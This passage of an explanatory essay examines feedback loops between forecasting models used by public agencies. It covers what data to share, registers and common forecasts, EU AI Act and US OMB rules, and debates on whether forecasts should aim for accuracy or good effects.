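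Economists call a cost that one party imposes on another an *externality*, and one standard remedy is a payment. Suppose a shared log would cost the department $20,000 a year and save the network $100,000. Both would gain if the network paid the department $50,000 a year to keep it. But neither is likely to propose this, because the network doesn't know about the kits and the department doesn't know who downloads its counts.

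The department may not have the information either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that jurisdictions without the data or staff to build a model often use a public tool or buy one from a vendor. A vendor could update the model without telling the department, so the purchase contract has to require the vendor to report changes.

### The least an acting agency would have to share

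The network could run many of the tests if the department shared five things, which include neither the model itself nor any patient's record:

| Item | Example | What the network can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | 3 March: north 62 cases, south 41 | Check whether cases rose before or after the forecast |
| Model version | Version 4 since 1 March | Look for a break in its data when the version changed |
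| Rule linking forecast to action | Extra kits wherever the forecast is 50 or more | Compare districts just below and just above 50 |
| Where the action took place | 5 March: 400 extra kits to the north | Weight case counts by search effort |
| Planned changes | From 1 June, the cutoff falls to 40 | Measure infections before and after the change |

The delivery log matters most for correcting the counts. If it shows that the north had twice its usual number of tests, the network can halve the north's 80 cases to get 40, the same as in the south. This works whether the department sent the kits because of a forecast, a complaint or a random draw.

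The forecasts and the rule let the network act earlier. If the forecast for the north is 62 and the cutoff is 50, the network knows that the north's count will probably jump once the kits arrive, and it can wait for hospital admissions to rise before opening a clinic. The department has to keep every forecast as first issued, because comparisons at the cutoff require the original forecasts.

Version dates help separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the features behind it. If version 3 forecast 45 for districts like the north and version 4 forecasts 62, the network can compare such districts before and after the version change, as long as the epidemic did not change in the same week.

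Advance notice of changes saves money on random surveys, because the network can survey just before and just after each change instead of every week.

The network also becomes an acting agency once its fever clinic opens, and it should then give the department the same five items. Even complete lists would not be enough in a case like the drought example, where every district received aid every time.

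### Ways to organize the sharing, and the case against each

In the most detailed arrangement, agencies attach a log of model use to each record. Akhil Vaid, who led the intensive care simulation at Mount Sinai, recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions and that government agencies issue guidelines, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* In the test-kit case, each positive result could include a note on whether it came from an extra kit, so that the network could count ordinary cases separately. However, some people who used an extra kit would have found an ordinary one without it.

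A note that a model rated someone likely to die, or to be arrested again, is sensitive in itself, and it is shared whenever the record is. The log can show that a score appeared on a doctor's screen, but not whether it changed the doctor's mind. As models spread, fewer records remain that no model has influenced. If five models each influence a random 30 percent of patients, only 17 percent of records are free of all five. In practice, the influenced patients would not be a random sample, because models tend to pick out the sickest.

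A shared register of forecasts would also help agencies the department has never heard of. Partial examples exist. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stored dated predictions, but not what anyone did because of them. FEWS NET's projections include a mark for aid, but the mark does not show how much aid arrived. Britain's public register lists algorithmic tools rather than forecasts, and it has only two police entries, which suggests that a voluntary register may stay nearly empty.

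The main objection to a register is gaming. A hospital that knows the cutoff is 50 has a reason to report a few more suspected cases when its district is at 48, much as the remdesivir rule rewarded higher counts. A public map of tomorrow's patrols would help burglars. Publishing the forecasts three months late would make them less useful to burglars and still leave the network time to correct its training data before a yearly retraining. The delay would not protect a fixed cutoff, because hospitals could work it out from old entries. The department could restrict access to agencies that sign a confidentiality agreement, but this would exclude the unknown users whom the register was meant to reach. Some agencies might also feed the forecasts into their own models, which would open a copying path.

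Giving notice before retraining is much easier. It would help agencies coordinate their timing, since errors can grow when two agencies take turns retraining, even if the same models would settle when retrained together. It would also warn agencies whose models have adjusted to an old error that someone is about to fix it. Agencies can't tell from a date alone how much will change, so the department could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and publish both forecasts. But a waiting period is dangerous in an outbreak, when a faulty model needs fixing at once. Notice also doesn't correct inflated counts if the agencies' models have settled on them.

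An independent statistical series that no agency uses to allocate resources would give everyone a common check. The antibody surveys in Switzerland and Indiana did this for short periods, but a continuous series is expensive. The department in the two-district example had 1,000 tests a week, while a random sample needed about 10,000 people to reliably detect a doubling of infections from 0.4 percent. Few people may defend the series' funding, since no agency's budget depends on it.

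The ban on using the series for allocation is hard to maintain, because officials will want to distribute kits using the best measure of infections they have. The ban matters most for figures that people report themselves, since households that know food aid depends on a hunger survey have a reason to overstate their hunger. Wastewater data are safer, although officials might still argue over where to put the samplers.

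#### One common forecast for everyone

If all the agencies used one forecast, nobody's model would be hidden from anyone else's. The feedback would remain, however. In the two-agency example, a common forecast f would replace both agencies' forecasts, so the average of each agency's data would be

1 + (0.3 + c) × f

The forecast still settles at 333 cases when c = 0.4 and still diverges when c = 0.8, but the common forecaster can now measure the whole effect. A noise test on one agency's forecast gives 0.3 after one round, while the same test on the common forecast gives 0.7 when c = 0.4 and 1.1 when c = 0.8.

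The drawback of a common forecast is that every agency using it shares its errors. If two separate forecasts each have a typical error of 10 cases and the errors are independent, their average has an error of about 7. Coupled agencies gain less from averaging because their errors are correlated. At c = 0.65, where the correlation was 0.80, the average would still have an error of 9.5. The most strongly coupled agencies therefore give up little accuracy by using a common forecast instead of averaging separate ones.

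This calculation leaves out two other advantages of separate forecasts. If they disagree sharply, someone may look for a fault in one of them, and if one disappears, the other is still available. When FEWS NET went offline in 2025, the Somali Red Crescent could consider the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification as a replacement only because the two systems were separate.

Two agencies in one city could reasonably start with the delivery log and notice of changes, which cost little and reveal nothing about individual patients. They could add a random survey after each large change in allocation. A shared forecast makes more sense once tests have shown that one agency's forecasts strongly affect the other's data.

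### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops, but only in *high-risk* systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems for listed sensitive uses. A forecast of infections by district probably falls outside both groups. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed.

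The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to design them to remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, reads this clause as covering online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. A model trained once on a fixed dataset falls outside the clause, but a loop that damaged its accuracy could still matter under the general duty to keep high-risk systems accurate throughout their lifecycle. A model retrained once a year falls between these two cases.

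The analysis also reads the Act's introductory notes as describing a system whose output influences its own later input. On that reading, the clause does not cover a spillover, because the health department's forecast distorts the network's data but does not affect the department's own. The clause might cover a full loop, since the forecast then affects the department's later data through the fever clinic. But the department could not trace that route from its own records alone, and the clause gives it no right to see the network's records.

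The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. They must also consider where the data came from and what the data are supposed to measure. If the network's model were high-risk, its provider would have to consider whether case counts measure infections.

The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to imposing a duty on cross-organization loops. It requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems in use and, "where relevant", analyze how they interact with other AI systems. *Recital 155* explains that this analysis includes interactions with other devices and software. A provider that took this seriously would look for the health department's model, but Article 72 does not oblige the department to answer its questions. The article also exempts sensitive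 operational data held by police, which could include the patrol logs that a court would need.

The Act, as amended in 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, has one rule that makes organizations exchange information. Anyone who supplies a model, service or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This might help if the network built the department's risk score into its own system, but a public table of case counts probably would not qualify.

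Another amendment lets organizations use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. It does not require them to look, and anyone who relies on it must not share those data with other parties. Two agencies therefore could not use it to pool patient records, though they could still exchange district forecasts and delivery logs.

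The requirements in Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. The amendments left the feedback clause unchanged but delayed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems in use before the rules start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

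### What US federal rules require

In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these practices to a decade of advocacy and describe them as conditions that must be in place within an agency before it can use AI.

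According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must assess a system's impact before and during its use and stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, says the required practices include ongoing monitoring for performance and possible harms.

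These duties leave much the same gap as the European ones, because each agency answers for its own systems. A learning agency can find out from an inventory that another agency runs a forecasting model, but a yearly list of uses doesn't show which district got which forecast in which week. The memo governs federal agencies, not city health departments, local police or private hospitals.

Laws about AI can also fail to cover feedback loops in which the agency acting on the forecast uses no AI. In July 2020, HHS divided remdesivir among the states using a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. A rule like that can distort another agency's training data as much as a machine learning model can.

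### Should a forecaster aim for accuracy or for good effects?

Agencies that share forecasts also have to agree on what the forecasts are for. Suppose the department expects 80 cases in the north but publishes 120, hoping that residents will be more careful. If they are, fewer people fall ill. But the network takes the 120 as an honest estimate and opens beds that stay empty.

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi discussed such choices in the 2023 article "Managing Performative Models". As Fybish and Susnjak summarize it, a model's influence is potentially good on the *appraisal* view, while on the *mitigation* view modelers should predict people's reactions and adjust for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, and mitigation may remove useful effects.

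Some critics go further and claim that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", as quoted in *Performative Paternalism* (2025). They argue that scientists who build a model to change behavior impose their own values while appearing only to follow the science, which takes the choice away from the public and policymakers. Van Basshuysen and colleagues take the middle position that changing an epidemic can count in a model's favor, but modelers should not design models to persuade.

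Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that aiming only for accuracy is no safer. A jobseeker whom a forecast marks as a hopeless case can be denied a training place and stay unemployed as a result, which makes the forecast accurate. They also reject choosing predictions for their good consequences, because officials often disagree about what counts as good, and a prediction that already contains one side's values cannot help them settle the disagreement. They propose predicting what would happen under each possible action.

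Suppose an employment office has one training place and two applicants. Ana's risk of long-term unemployment is 60 percent without training and 40 percent with it, while Ben's is 40 percent without and 35 percent with. An official who saw only the risks without training might judge Ana beyond help and choose Ben for efficiency. A colleague who wanted to help the worst-off would choose Ana. If both officials saw the risks with training too, they would see that it lowers Ana's risk by 20 points and Ben's by 5, so both would have reason to choose Ana.

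Zezulka and Genin report a similar pattern in Swiss records. High-risk workers were less likely to get places in the most effective programs, even though they stood to benefit most. Favoring them would do more to narrow the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work, without raising long-term unemployment overall. Real disputes will not always be resolved this way, because the people at highest risk sometimes benefit least from help.

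Predictions for each action are also the most useful kind for an agency that learns from them. If the department published "40 recorded cases in the north with ordinary testing, 80 with the extra kits", the network would know that the difference came from testing. The department could still try to do good, but openly, by choosing where to send the kits rather than by altering the numbers.

This solution suits decisions about who gets what, where the possible actions are known. It is harder to apply when people react to the forecast itself, because the department cannot list everything they might do. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen notes that a prediction has little power to change events if few people hear it and fewer believe it. A forecast on the front page of a newspaper may have much more power.
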